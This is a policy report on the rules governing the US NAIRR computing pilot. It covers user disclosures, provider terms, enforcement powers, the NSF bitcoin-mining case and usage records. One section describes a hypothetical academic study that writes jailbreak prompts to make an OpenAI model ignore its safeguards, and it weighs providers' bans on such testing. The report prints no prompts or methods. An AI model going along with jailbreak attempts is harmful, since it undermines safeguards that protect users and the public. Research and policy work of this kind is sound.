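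*Chapter II* of NSF's guide for grant applicants has disclosure rules of this kind. It covers disclosures before and after an award, and violations of the rules for either.

S. 4441 would require the programme office to make sure that NAIRR conforms to the memorandum, and to name one of its staff as the contact for research security. If the office delegated work to another body, as NSF has done with the Operations Center, that body would also have to name one of its leaders as a contact. The 2023 bill would have required a contact only at the organisation that was to operate NAIRR.

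It is less clear what conforming would mean for individual users. The memorandum's disclosure rules mainly concern senior researchers who receive federal money, whereas NAIRR provides computing time, and many of its users are students. A professor with an NSF grant has already made the disclosures to NSF, but a non-profit researcher funded by a private foundation may never have made them to any agency, and most doctoral students have not. The programme office would have to choose between collecting disclosures from everyone with an account, which would be slow, and accepting those that project leaders had already made elsewhere. If it chose the latter, a doctoral student who joined after the project began would still have an account because the professor had vouched for them.

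## Which rules bind a user after the award

A researcher who wins an allocation has to follow the NAIRR pilot's general conditions, the provider's contract and acceptable use policy, their university's policies, and federal law on exports and sanctions. Each body can give permission only on its own behalf, so NAIRR's approval of a project does not lift a provider's ban. Where these rules differ, the user has to follow the strictest one.

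### NAIRR's conditions

The pilot's requirements are fairly light. A project must have an AI component, use its resources within 12 months and make its research products openly available, according to Dahan and colleagues. Teams must also actively share their results with other researchers and explain in the proposal how they will do so. Projects in the first round of applications were intended to last six months, according to the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. The pilot sets no upper limit on how much computing a project may request, according to its FAQ.

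The openness condition is not entirely clear. Applicants must declare any restrictions on access in their proposals, and Michael and Middelkoop give "proprietary datasets or outputs" as an example. A start-up could therefore declare that it will keep its model private, although its research products are supposed to be open. Publishing a paper about the model might satisfy the condition, but the guidance does not settle this.

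These conditions are closer to expectations than to legally enforceable promises. The pilot's public guidance mentions no contract between the researcher and NSF, and NSF has paid the researcher no money that it could reclaim. If a professor promises to release a dataset and never does, the pilot could hold that against the next application, but NSF would probably struggle to get a court to order the release. A professor whose salary comes from an NSF grant, however, is bound by that grant's own terms, including those on data sharing.

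### The provider, the university and the law

Users accept the provider's terms by ticking a box or using the service, and American courts generally enforce agreements made this way. The agreement is with the provider, and NSF is not normally a party to it. A company can enforce its ban on spam, for example, but its standard terms give it no reason to care whether a team publishes its results.

Users of university systems also accept terms online. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), people accept the rules when they create an account and again every 12 months. ACCESS wrote the policy for its own projects, but it allocates time on some of the same machines as NAIRR, so NAIRR users on those machines probably accept this policy or a similar one.

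The home university's rules bind its staff through their employment and its students through their enrolment. A university may require an ethics board to approve a study of human subjects, or forbid staff to put student records on an outside cloud, but it cannot loosen a provider's rules. For example, FABRIC, an NSF-funded network testbed in the pilot, allows a campus to have supplementary policies, but they "cannot diminish" FABRIC's own.

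Export-control and sanctions law binds users whether or not they have agreed to it. Export controls cover some software and technical data as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. Most research intended for open publication is exempt, including much of what NAIRR supports. NAIRR generally accepts users of any nationality, so a project that uses controlled code has to keep it from any team members the law bars from receiving it.

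Some providers avoid these problems by making rules that are stricter than the law. NERSC, a DOE computing centre in California, bans export-controlled code and data. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), another DOE laboratory, bars people on the Treasury's sanctions list, as the law requires. Its *Appropriate Use Policy* also excludes citizens of countries including Iran, Cuba and North Korea, even if they live in the US. Neither centre is on Dahan and colleagues' lists of NAIRR resources. But if a NAIRR provider had NLR's rule, an Iranian doctoral student in Ohio could meet the pilot's general conditions and still not get an account.

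### What the providers' terms contain

The table compares six documents: Microsoft's Azure sponsorship offer, AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026), AWS's acceptable use policy (2021), which still applies, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and the ACCESS policy. It includes only some of their prohibitions.

| Terms | What users may not do | Monitoring they accept | Who can change the terms | NAIRR or NSF named? |
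| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure sponsorship offer | Mine cryptocurrency, attack networks, send spam, break the law, or do anything that could harm Microsoft or others | Must document their use if Microsoft asks | Microsoft sets the cap and end date; the offer gives no procedure for changes | Neither |
| AWS Customer Agreement | Breach the contract, miss payments, or endanger AWS's systems or other customers | AWS uses account information under its privacy notice | AWS; continued use counts as acceptance | Neither |
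| AWS acceptable use policy | Break the law, violate others' rights, promote violence or child abuse, breach security, send spam | AWS may investigate any suspected violation | AWS, by posting a new version | Neither |
| OpenAI usage policies | Develop weapons, get round safeguards, carry out unsolicited safety testing, train competing models on outputs | OpenAI monitors use and enforces its policies | OpenAI, by posting a new version | Neither |
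| Anthropic usage policy | Develop weapons; without permission, get round safeguards or train models on outputs | A safeguards team runs detection and monitoring | Anthropic, which emails customers about updates | Neither |
| ACCESS policy | Use machines for financial gain or for work outside the approved project | ACCESS logs use and may share the logs with cooperating organisations | ACCESS; users accept the policy again every year | NSF only |

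None of the six mentions NAIRR, and only ACCESS mentions NSF. As far as the public documents show, NAIRR users get the ordinary customer terms at a special price. NSF and a company may have privately agreed on other terms, but a researcher who had never seen that agreement could not cite it in a dispute.

The companies can also change the rules partway through a project. OpenAI posted its current policies on 21 October 2026 and applied them from 20 November. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary on a website that tracks companies' terms. A team that began a 12-month project in the summer would have to check its plan against both. The changes AWS made to its customer agreement in May and June 2026 mattered less, since they mostly concerned customers in Mexico, Japan and India. FABRIC, a university system, also reserves the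 right to change its terms at any time.

#### Azure

It is unclear whether NAIRR's Azure credits come under the sponsorship offer. The offer is by invitation only and does not mention the pilot, but both the offer and Microsoft's description of its NAIRR contribution exclude products that customers must get through the Azure Marketplace. Researchers who reach Azure through CloudBank may be subject to different terms.

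Under the offer, a customer pays nothing until they reach a usage cap or an end date, both of which Microsoft gives in the invitation email. For example, a team might have a cap of $50,000 and an end date of 30 June. If it reaches the cap in mid-April, measured at list prices, Microsoft disables the subscription then. If it has used only $20,000 by 30 June, it loses the remaining $30,000. Azure can therefore enforce a time limit automatically, whereas someone has to apply NAIRR's 12-month rule.

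The customer must pay any charges after the free period ends, and any charges for excluded products from the start. Microsoft does not ask for a payment method, but the free price also ends if the account is associated with an Enterprise Agreement, the bulk contract that large organisations sign with Microsoft. That contract's prices and terms then apply, so a professor who uses the wrong account could leave the university with a large bill. AWS requires a credit card from every recipient of its separate research credits, but says it does not charge the card for eligible services.

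Microsoft may also remove virtual machines from a subscription that has been inactive for more than 90 days and incurs no charges. It gives notice and keeps the data, but a team that paused to wait for new data would have to set up its machines again.

Under its offer, Microsoft gives credits to educational institutions on the understanding that it will not, as a result, "be subject to any reporting requirements". The clause appears in a notice about bribery, gifts and procurement, so it was probably meant for ethics disclosures. Still, a company could cite it to resist a new duty to report NAIRR usage.

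#### AWS

AWS has few rules about what customers compute. Its acceptable use policy contains six prohibitions, mostly on crime, violence and attacks on other systems. Its customer agreement, as copied by ConductAtlas, allows suspension on grounds that include security risks, possible fraud, missed payments and insolvency. None of these grounds concerns departing from a research proposal.

Under the agreement, AWS also promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government unless the law or a binding order requires it, and to tell the customer about such an order if it legally can. This helps protect researchers' privacy, but it also means that NSF could not read a team's code or data just by asking AWS.

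AWS gives customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function of a service. This notice protects a NAIRR project if AWS retires a product, but not if AWS stops donating credits.

#### Hosted models

OpenAI and Anthropic regulate what people do with their models much more closely, and their limits on training with model outputs fit badly with NAIRR's preference for openness. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs, including labels, scores and corrections as well as text, to prepare training data for models meant as substitutes for its own. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation.

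The pilot's focus areas include creating open-source models and datasets. A team might use an OpenAI model to write 100,000 worked answers to chemistry questions and release them so that others can train open models. NAIRR's reviewers could reasonably like the idea, but the team would probably breach OpenAI's policy if it intended the data for training general-purpose models that compete with OpenAI's. A team that published the same answers only to document an evaluation would have a better case, because OpenAI allows research and benchmarking. Someone else could still train a model on the published answers, and the two companies' terms don't make clear how far the team that published them would be responsible.

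OpenAI requires prior approval from intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models, but not from those who only use a model to power an application's features. Michael and Middelkoop's sample request for OpenAI access comes from a public data service with about a million users a month. That service would probably not need approval, but a university that resold raw model access to other NAIRR teams would.

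These rules still apply when a user gets a model through another company. Anthropic applies its policy to people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers, so they have to follow both the cloud provider's terms and Anthropic's.

### Privacy, security and intellectual property

Each resource has its own privacy and security rules, so a project allowed on one may be forbidden on another. NERSC, for example, bans protected health information, which rules out work with patient records. The National Research Platform, a computing network shared by many universities, also excludes certain restricted data under its policy, the *NRP AUP*. By contrast, the pilot offers the NSDS Secure Compute Environment, a closed system built for privacy-preserving analysis of federal data.

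The Operations Center's security requirements could narrow these differences, although NSF describes the pilot's governance as "light-weight".

Intellectual property is similar. The pilot's FAQ has no common rule on who owns an invention or a trained model, so a team with commercial plans has to ask the provider. The answers vary here too:

- NERSC does not permit proprietary results at all.
- At NLR, if a federal grant pays for the use of the machines, the grant's terms on intellectual property apply.
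- ACCESS forbids use for financial gain and reserves its allocations for education and for research intended for publication.

The ACCESS rule could be a problem for start-ups, which exist to make money. A start-up might argue that its federally funded project is research and that any profit will come later. It would be wise to get the provider's view in writing before putting a product on the same account.

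### When a company forbids what NAIRR approved

Suppose a professor wants to measure how often an OpenAI model gives dangerous advice on chemistry. The team plans to ask it 2,000 ordinary questions and score the answers, and also to write 500 prompts designed to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, known as jailbreaking. NAIRR's reviewers approve the plan, which fits the pilot's interest in AI security and trust, and the matching committee gives the team OpenAI credits.

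OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking, so the ordinary questions are probably fine. But the jailbreaks probably violate its bans on "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", which have no general exception for academics.

The professor could reasonably argue that OpenAI solicited the testing, because the company pledged its credits for research on AI safety and evaluations, and its representative could have read the proposal before the committee assigned them. But that argument addresses only one of the two bans. OpenAI grants exceptions to its policies to specific partners case by case, and these may require written terms and cover only the approved use. A decision to award credits does not obviously count as an exception.

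OpenAI's policy therefore prevails on its system, and OpenAI decides whether to make an exception. NAIRR's approval entitles the team to request a service, and the pilot has no stated power to waive a provider's rules. If OpenAI refused, the team could run the first part of the study and either drop the second or ask the pilot to move it to another resource.

Anthropic's rules have much the same effect, although it is a little clearer how to get permission. The company bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization" and runs verification programmes through which researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A study of dangerous chemistry might not fit either programme, in which case the professor would have to ask Anthropic directly. Anthropic also tailors contracts for some government customers, but NAIRR's academic users are not obviously among them.

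The companies have good reason to require permission, because a professor's jailbreak looks much like a criminal's, and someone planning an attack could claim to be doing research. The drawback is that researchers need permission from the company they are studying. As a simple fix, the matching committee could require written authorisation along with the credits whenever reviewers approve this kind of testing. The company would still decide, but the researchers would know the answer before they started.

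The team could also download an open model and test it on DeltaAI. OpenAI's policy would not apply there, but the model's licence and the university's rules would. The results might not hold for OpenAI's models.

### When NAIRR's approval is narrower than the company's rules

Suppose a team wins 200,000 GPU-hours on a company's H100s to train a model that finds tumours in medical scans. Two months later, it decides to train a general-purpose language model instead. If the chips run at about 40% of their rated speed, the award provides about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 but far less than the largest training runs use today.

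The new plan breaks none of the AWS or Azure rules described above. The team isn't attacking anyone or mining cryptocurrency, and a long training run keeps the GPUs busy, as Microsoft prefers. Microsoft could ask the team to document its use, but the team could truthfully describe a lawful project. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would matter only if the team trained on their models' outputs.

The same change would be a breach on a machine under the ACCESS policy, which limits users to work consistent with the goals in their approved request. The project's leader, the provider and the organisation that granted access can each tell the user to stop.

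NAIRR's public conditions for users contain no equally explicit sentence. But reviewers judged the scans project on its merits and estimated what it would need, so it is hard to read the award as permission to train something else. The company's permission does not change this, because the company decides only whether a customer has broken the company's terms. NAIRR decides whether the new work falls within the award, starting with the pilot's allocation team and presumably moving to the programme office if the team disagrees.

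Most changes are less blatant. Researchers often find that their first method does not work, and it would be silly to make reviewers approve every change to a model's design. ACCESS requires the work to be consistent with the project's goals, which leaves room for a new method. It would be harder to judge a team that first trained a general language model, planning to adapt it later to write reports on the scans. The professor could call this a step towards the approved goal, while a reviewer might see a different project that needed far more computing.

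The pilot publishes no test for telling these apart and no procedure for approving a change of plan. The closest thing is its process for requesting extra resources, but a team with enough GPU-hours doesn't need it. The pilot may therefore not learn about the language model until the team reports on its progress.

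## Who can detect and punish a breach

Teams write their own progress reports and submit them after the computing is done. To stop a breach earlier, someone has to see what the user is doing, judge it against a rule and impose a penalty. A fair system also needs someone to hear appeals. In the NAIRR pilot, six kinds of organisation share these four powers. One is NSF's Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud and waste in the agency's programmes and reports to Congress.

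In the table, "P" marks a power that a public document or a reported case supports, and "I" marks one inferred from the organisation's general role.

| Organisation | Seeing the conduct | Judging it | Imposing a penalty | Hearing an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Monitors its own systems (P) | Applies its own terms (P) | Suspends or closes accounts (P) | Reviews its own decision, if it chooses (I) |
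| University centre or DOE laboratory | Monitors its own systems (P) | Applies its own rules; under ACCESS's policy, also checks work against the approved project (P) | Suspends or closes accounts (P) | Reviews its own decision, if it chooses (I) |
| NAIRR allocations team | Coordinates usage reports (P); reads progress reports (I) | Decides whether work fits the award (I) | Reduces or withdraws the allocation (I) | Reconsiders, or passes the case to the programme office (I) |
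| NSF, including the programme office | Hears from providers, users and investigators (I) | Applies grant terms (P); interprets NAIRR's conditions (I) | Ends grants, excludes people from federal awards (P) | Hears challenges to exclusions (P) |
| NSF's inspector general | Investigates and can demand documents (P) | Makes findings and recommendations (P) | None; refers cases to NSF or prosecutors (P) | None (I) |
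| User's university | Monitors its own systems and hears from others (P) | Applies its rules for staff and students (P) | Disciplines or expels (P) | Runs its own appeals (I) |

Most of the evidence on university centres and DOE laboratories comes from universities, so I assume the laboratories act in much the same way. DOE also has its own inspector general.

The team that switched from tumour scans to a language model shows the gaps most clearly. The company's engineers can see a long training run but have little reason to compare it with a research proposal. The allocations team knows what the reviewers approved but does not run the machine. NSF can exclude someone from federal awards, but only after somebody tells it what happened.

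The NAIRR Pilot's governance page lists no body responsible for discipline or appeals. The allocations team can presumably withdraw time it has awarded, but the page gives neither grounds nor a procedure for doing so. The Operations Center may not fill this gap, because NSF's list of its duties includes no power to punish anyone who ignores its security requirements. However, the center must build access controls into the new portal where appropriate, so it may be able to stop a user from making new requests.

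ACCESS has clearer rules. It makes one official, the Allocation Coordinator, responsible for enforcing and interpreting its allocation policies. But it describes no way to appeal the loss of an account. The only appeal it describes is for applicants who contest the review of one of the largest requests. They have four weeks to appeal, and the original reviewers look at the request again if possible.

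### Suspensions and smaller allocations

Suspension is the fastest penalty because a provider can disable an account immediately, without asking NSF. But a company's suspension covers only its own systems. A team that lost its Azure account could still use any time it had on a university machine, unless someone told the university. ACCESS can cut off more, because a user who breaches its policy or one provider's rules may lose access to both ACCESS's services and the providers' machines.

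An allocations team can also reduce what a project receives. For small and medium projects, ACCESS releases at most half of the available credit at the start and the rest only after a progress report. The final report must describe any significant departure from the original plan. A team that had changed its project would therefore have to explain the change or lie at least once before getting the full amount. The NAIRR pilot also requires progress reports, but the summary by Dahan and colleagues does not mention withholding part of an award until they arrive.

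Some centres cut allocations by formula. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes how the DOE computing centre compares a project's use with the quarterly estimates in its proposal, and takes time away from projects that fall behind. New projects are exempt for 60 days, and anyone who loses time can ask DOE for more. This is queue management rather than punishment, and it doesn't detect teams that use their hours for something other than the approved work. Still, it shows that a provider can routinely compare use with an approved plan.

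### Federal remedies

The federal government has heavier penalties in its grant regulations. Under 2 CFR part 200, an agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs or terminate an award when the recipient breaks the terms. Under 2 CFR part 180, it can exclude a person or organisation from federal awards across the whole government, either through a suspension, which is temporary and usually imposed during an investigation, or through a debarment, which lasts for a fixed period, generally up to three years but sometimes longer. Whoever faces debarment gets notice and can contest it before it becomes final.

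NSF uses both sets of powers. The NSF inspector general's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2016) describes a Texas university that did not tell the agency that a leader had been away for nine of the project's first 12 months. NSF suspended the award and later terminated it, which freed $300,000.

Breaches of eligibility rules can be expensive too. The same report describes a New York research foundation that returned more than $330,000 after problems that included awarding scholarships to ineligible students. It also describes a Texas company whose ownership made it ineligible for small-business grants. NSF withheld the final $75,000 and sought about $700,000 more. NSF later settled with an ineligible small business, apparently the same one, for just over $100,000.

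These cases closely resemble the hard cases under NAIRR's eligibility rules, such as a start-up whose grant runs out or a student whom nobody checked. But in these cases NSF had paid money and could ask for it back, whereas it has nothing to recover when a company donates GPU-hours.

The inspector general cannot impose any of these penalties. The office can subpoena documents, including from private companies, so it could in principle obtain a cloud company's logs even if NSF had no contract with that company. It recommends action to NSF or refers the case to the Justice Department. NSF does not always agree with the office. According to the office's September 2014 report, its auditors had questioned $6.3 million of costs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and NSF upheld only $43,551.

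Exclusion is also fairly rare. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) counted 11 government-wide suspensions, debarments and voluntary exclusions in six months, at an agency with a budget of about $7.5 billion a year. I expect NSF to save this penalty for serious misuse, and not to debar a professor for training a model that the access conditions don't allow.

### Users with no federal money

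The NAIRR Pilot requires only start-ups and small businesses to have a federal grant, so a researcher at a non-profit might have a salary from a private foundation, computing from Azure credits, and no federal grant.

Part 200 would be of little use here because there is no grant to terminate. NSF's December 2025 changes to its award rules apply to "grants and cooperative agreements", and a company's donated credits are not clearly either. Misusing the credits would not normally breach the terms of an unrelated NSF grant held by the researcher's employer.

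Part 180 reaches further because it covers nonprocurement transactions, a broad class of dealings with the government that need not involve any transfer of federal funds. It also applies to people who may reasonably be expected to take part in such a transaction in future, which includes most academic researchers. The grounds for debarment include serious violations of a public agreement and a catch-all for conduct that shows a person is not responsible enough to deal with the government. NSF could therefore probably exclude a NAIRR user who had committed serious fraud, even if the user had never received federal funds.

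But NSF might have to argue the point. The researcher's lawyer could say that the only agreement in question was with Microsoft, and that misusing a company's gift is a matter for the company. Debarment would also have little effect on someone who never intended to apply for federal money. It would matter more if it also barred the person from NAIRR, but the pilot's published eligibility rules do not mention debarment. NSF could remove much of this doubt by stating in NAIRR's conditions that every allocation, including one on donated resources, is a transaction covered by part 180.

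Criminal law also applies without a grant. It is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement that matters to a federal agency's decision, so an applicant who invented a university post could face prosecution. An applicant who described a real project and later changed it would not have lied, so prosecutors would have to show that the applicant planned the change from the start. They have alleged this in grant cases. The 2018 report describes the indictment of a professor and a colleague, partly for seeking small-business grants that they intended to spend on other projects, though in that case prosecutors could trace the money.

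Switching projects also wouldn't usually count as research misconduct, which is the subject of much of the inspector general's work. NSF OIG defines research misconduct as plagiarism, fabrication and falsification, and a team can run an unapproved project without doing any of these.

### The bitcoin case

The best-documented misuse of NSF-funded computers happened years before NAIRR. In its March 2014 report to Congress, NSF OIG described a researcher who had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. He used more than $150,000 of NSF-supported computing to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000.

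NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* explains how the centres caught the researcher. One weekend, staff at one centre noticed that his account had an open connection to a site outside the US. They cut the connection and checked whether someone had broken into the account. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes as part of his research, but the processes turned out to be mining bitcoin.

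The centre then alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, which checked his recent activity on their machines. A second centre found more mining, which he had started remotely from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze the accounts of his whole research group. They also told his university, which found him mining another currency, Litecoin, on its own computers.

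The penalties took much longer. NSF ended his access to all the supercomputers it funded and suspended him from awards across the federal government. The inspector general found too little evidence of criminal intent for a prosecution but recommended a three-year debarment and recovery of the costs in September 2014. NSF then proposed a five-year debarment but eventually settled for an 18-month voluntary exclusion and 100 hours of community service. The inspector general reported this outcome in March 2016, two years after first describing the case.

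The government gained from the delay. The inspector general had recommended treating the bitcoins as programme income, meaning money that a federally funded project earns. The researcher had mined about 78 of them, and by the time of the 2018 report their sale had returned almost $820,000 to NSF, more than five times the cost of the computing. If the government sold them all, it got about $10,500 for each.

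The system worked because of conditions that NAIRR's companies may not share. The centres' staff looked into an odd connection, didn't accept the first explanation, and warned other centres with the same funder. NSF had paid for the machines and had a clear interest in the result.

### The same conduct on donated credits

A large cloud company would probably notice cryptocurrency mining. Criminals often mine on stolen accounts and leave the owner or the cloud company with the bill, so cloud companies look for it. Microsoft could also enforce its own ban on mining without knowing what NSF had approved. I see no reason to think a company would be worse than a university centre at catching this particular abuse, and it may well be better.

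No public NAIRR document requires a company that suspends a user to tell NSF, the user's university or the other providers. If the company told no one, a second company would have to discover the mining for itself, the university might never look at its own machines, and the inspector general might not hear about the case.

If NSF did hear of the breach, it could still try to exclude the researcher, most easily if he also had a federal grant. Recovering the cost would be much harder, because the company, not NSF, would have lost the $150,000 of computing. The company would also have to decide whether to try to recover the coins. It might well only close the account, since a lawsuit against a university researcher would be slow and attract publicity.

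The inspector general's authority is not entirely clear either. The office investigates people and organisations that "receive awards from, conduct business with, or work for NSF". Someone who applies through an NSF-led programme to use a company's computing resources arguably does business with NSF, but I know of no case that has tested this.

Insiders may also be less willing to report a breach. Federal law protects employees of NSF grantees from retaliation if they report misuse of federal funds, and the 2016 report describes an investigation under that law. A laboratory technician who reported misuse of donated credits might not be protected, because the credits did not come from the government.

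Cryptocurrency mining is easy to distinguish from research into tumour scans, but it is a dated example. Specialised chips have made mining bitcoin on GPUs unprofitable, so a dishonest NAIRR user today would be more likely to do paid work for a company or resell access to a hosted model. A model company would have a commercial reason to stop the resale, since it would lose customers. The paid work would look like any other training run, and a cloud company would have little reason to ask who was paying for it.

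The programme office could require any provider that suspends a NAIRR account to report the suspension and the reason to the allocations team within a few days. The team could then warn other providers and the university. Most donors could probably accept this rule because it would not require them to hand over code, data or detailed logs.

### Published enforcement on NAIRR

No published enforcement action against a NAIRR allocation holder is known. The pilot's public pages on governance and allocations mention none. The bitcoin case that the inspector general described involved earlier NSF-funded machines, not NAIRR.

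This is weak evidence about how often users break the rules. Companies rarely announce that they have suspended a customer, and the pilot does not appear to keep a public list of withdrawn allocations. An outsider cannot tell whether there were no serious breaches among the roughly 900 teams and educators, or several that providers missed or dealt with privately.

The nearest example is ACCESS, which tightened its eligibility rules in 2025 and then announced that it was terminating the accounts of users with prohibited foreign associations. It did not say how many users were affected or name them. Where the only problem was a missing or mismatched affiliation, it let existing allocations continue. This shows that a body without its own supercomputers can enforce eligibility rules across many providers, but those providers had already agreed to work within ACCESS's system.

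### What companies have reason to police

Companies have good reasons to police some kinds of misuse. Fraud and unpaid bills cost them money. Someone who attacks other networks from a company's servers can expose it to lawsuits, complaints from other customers and police inquiries. A model developer also has reason to stop people from using its model to build weapons or train a competing model. Companies spend heavily on preventing such misuse by their ordinary customers, and NAIRR users get the same scrutiny at no cost to NSF.

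Companies have much less reason to check whether work fits an NSF-approved purpose. By the time a project starts, the company has already promised the computing, and it gains nothing if a team approved to study tumour scans sticks to them. A team that switches to a language model may even be a better future customer. Checking also takes skilled staff, and a week of a specialist's time could easily cost a third of a $16,000 award of access to a hosted model. Asking academics to justify their experiments would also annoy people the company hopes to win over.

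Companies might reply that they have more at stake than this. A news story about someone using a donated cluster to train something dangerous, or to do work for a sanctioned firm, would embarrass the donor even if the donor had broken no rule. Companies may also want to keep good relations with NSF as NAIRR becomes permanent, particularly since NSF now buys cloud time through CloudBank. In Deep Partnerships, they also work directly with the researchers.

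The argument from partnership is the most convincing because it rests on regular contact. Microsoft, for example, promised that its own experts would help the teams it supported. Those experts would probably notice if a drug project turned into something unrelated, and Microsoft would care because it wanted results in the fields it had chosen. It had at most three projects to follow, so it could pay attention to each one, which a company with dozens of small awards could not do.

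Reputation works less well because it gives a company reason to prevent scandals, and most changes of purpose would never cause one. When a company finds something embarrassing, concern for its reputation can also lead it to close the account without telling anyone. The hope of renewal is also a weak motive, because NSF can reward careful enforcement only if it can assess it, and the pilot has announced no such assessment.

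Even a close partner would put its own goals first. If a team supported by Microsoft switched from drug discovery to chip design, another of the company's chosen topics, Microsoft might welcome the change. But NSF's reviewers would have approved a drug project, so it would be up to NSF or the allocations team to object if they learned of the switch.

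## What usage records exist and who holds them

NSF would need evidence of what a team ran to learn that it had switched from drug discovery to chip design. The machine's operator has that evidence first. Under the pilot's call for proposals, resource providers collect usage data and share it centrally. The pilot may then pass it on to federal agencies and researchers, usually in aggregate.

If 20 projects on one cloud used 300,000 GPU-hours in a month, an agency that received only the total could not tell that one had used half. The allocations team probably gets figures for each project, since it manages their allocations. But the pilot does not appear to have published what providers must report, how often, or how accurately.

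| Record | Usual unit | Who creates it | Who else can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public award list | Resources awarded | The pilot | Anyone |
| Progress and final reports | A written account | The project's leader | The pilot |
| Scheduler log | Jobs, nodes and hours | The university centre | ACCESS's metrics team |
| Cloud bill | Dollars and hours for each service | The cloud company | The customer, and CloudBank for accounts it manages |
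| Token count | Tokens in and out | The model company | The customer |

### Awards, reports and unused time

The records that are easiest to find contain the least information about how much computation teams ran. The public award list shows only what a team was allowed to use. NSF says NAIRR has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, but those counts don't show how many GPU-hours they ran.

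The amount of computing a project is awarded can differ greatly from the amount it has used. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, NERSC (2024) found that more than half of the projects at its DOE computing centre had used less than 8% of their allocation for the year, and more than 20% had used none. A project that spread its work evenly would have used close to 25%. Many of these projects presumably caught up later, but in March their awards were a poor measure of the computing they had done.

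Progress reports are better evidence of what a team was trying to do than of how much computing it used. In its first round, the NAIRR Pilot asked for about two paragraphs after one month, the same after three months, and three pages at the end. The instructions did not call for logs or a count of GPU-hours. A team could write an honest report of that length without revealing how much computing each experiment took.

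ACCESS's rules on unused time depend on a running balance for each project. On the machines ACCESS allocates, projects forfeit any time left when their allocation ends. A provider may also cut a large remaining balance when a project asks for more time, and the largest projects must explain substantial underuse when they apply to renew. For resources with no accounting charges, the project's leader must instead describe in words how the team used them.

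### Scheduler logs

A user of a university supercomputer submits a job, which is a program plus a request for a number of nodes and a length of time. A scheduler, such as Slurm, holds the job in a queue, starts it when enough nodes are free, and logs when it began and ended. The centre turns these logs into usage records, which it sends to ACCESS.

ACCESS and the centres exchange data through a system called AMIE. According to ACCESS's *AMIE Documentation*, the system sends each centre information about new allocations in data packets with an agreed format. Connecting to AMIE can take a developer several weeks, and ACCESS staff check by hand that a new provider can create accounts, track usage and report it.

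XSEDE's *Usage API* sets out what a record of one job contains. ACCESS has since replaced XSEDE, so the current format may differ. The centre must give the user, project, machine, number of nodes, charge, and times of submission, start and end. It may add details such as the job's name, memory and number of CPU cores. The record has no field for the number of GPUs, how busy they were, or what the job was for.

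If a team runs a job for 24 hours on ten of the San Diego centre's new H100 servers, the record shows ten nodes and 24 hours. Someone who knows that each server has four GPUs can work out that the team had 960 GPU-hours available. Those fields would be the same if the program used only one GPU in each server. The job's name might help distinguish the two cases, but the user chooses it.

The charge is not a reliable measure of computation either. ACCESS notes in its data catalogue that a centre may charge more for a job that jumps the queue. A centre may also refund a job, which returns the project's hours even though the chips ran. Each centre sets its own exchange rate between its machine's units and ACCESS credits, one of which equals one CPU-hour on the San Diego centre's Expanse. This is a sensible way to manage a shared budget, but the raw logs would be a better source for counting arithmetic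 operations.

A team at the University at Buffalo gathers the records in a database called XDMoD. XDMoD receives the usage that centres report for accounting and, separately, their scheduler logs. Comparing the two could reveal clerical mistakes, although the same centre supplies both. *ACCESS Metrics* (Weeden, 2024) lists the NAIRR pilot and CloudBank among the programmes whose usage the team collects. The slides do not specify whether this includes computing donated by companies.

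The database has counted jobs well but recorded less about what they were. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) used it to study the 16 months to December 2023. Nearly every machine reported its jobs, but some had never sent detailed performance data. To estimate the growth of AI, the team looked at GPU jobs that ran Python, the language most AI researchers use, which they could identify on only one machine. They thought AI was the likely reason these jobs were growing. They were probably right, but even with such good access to the records, they had to infer which jobs were AI.

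The same study found a larger gap in the records of who was computing. Many scientists use supercomputers through gateways, websites that run specialised software for them. The supercomputer logs all of a gateway's jobs under one shared account, so the gateway has to report the real users separately. About 35,000 people ran jobs this way, three times as many as ran them directly, but 13 of the 25 gateways gave no information about their users. ACCESS's *Science Gateway Usage Reporting* requires gateways to supply details such as user names. Gateway jobs took only 3% of the computing, so the gap affects eligibility checks much more than usage totals.

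ACCESS already has a fuller template for usage reports. It asks centres that report from outside its allocation system to provide their scheduler logs and to state how many GPUs the machine has, whether jobs share nodes, who the users are and where they work. NSF staff can see the results. The programme office could ask every NAIRR provider for the same information, though a company might object to handing over its customers' names.

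### Cloud bills and token counts

A cloud company meters each service and multiplies the amount used by a price. An itemised bill might list 720 hours of an eight-GPU server, 40 terabytes of storage and some data transfer. That bill shows that the customer rented 5,760 GPU-hours. If the pilot receives only the dollar total, it lacks most of this information.

CloudBank is an intermediary between the cloud company and the researcher. According to ACCESS's *CyberInfrastructure Description Repository*, CloudBank creates the cloud accounts, continuously monitors usage and charges it to the project's allocation. The university team that runs CloudBank therefore has its own record of spending, although the figures presumably come from the cloud companies' meters. The team also has a reason to dispute a bill that looks too high, because NSF is paying. With donated credits, an overcharge costs NSF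 nothing, so only the researcher has much reason to complain.

It is unclear how much of this reaches the central database. ACCESS lists commercial cloud usage on one page among the reports it plans to add to XDMoD, and on another among those XDMoD already provides.

Hosted models use another unit, the token, which is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Model companies charge for both input and output tokens. Michael and Middelkoop's slides show applicants a sample request for OpenAI access, labeled "Excellent", that estimates 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, at $5 and $15 per million. The request lists the cost as $1,335 a month, but at those prices it should be $1,375.

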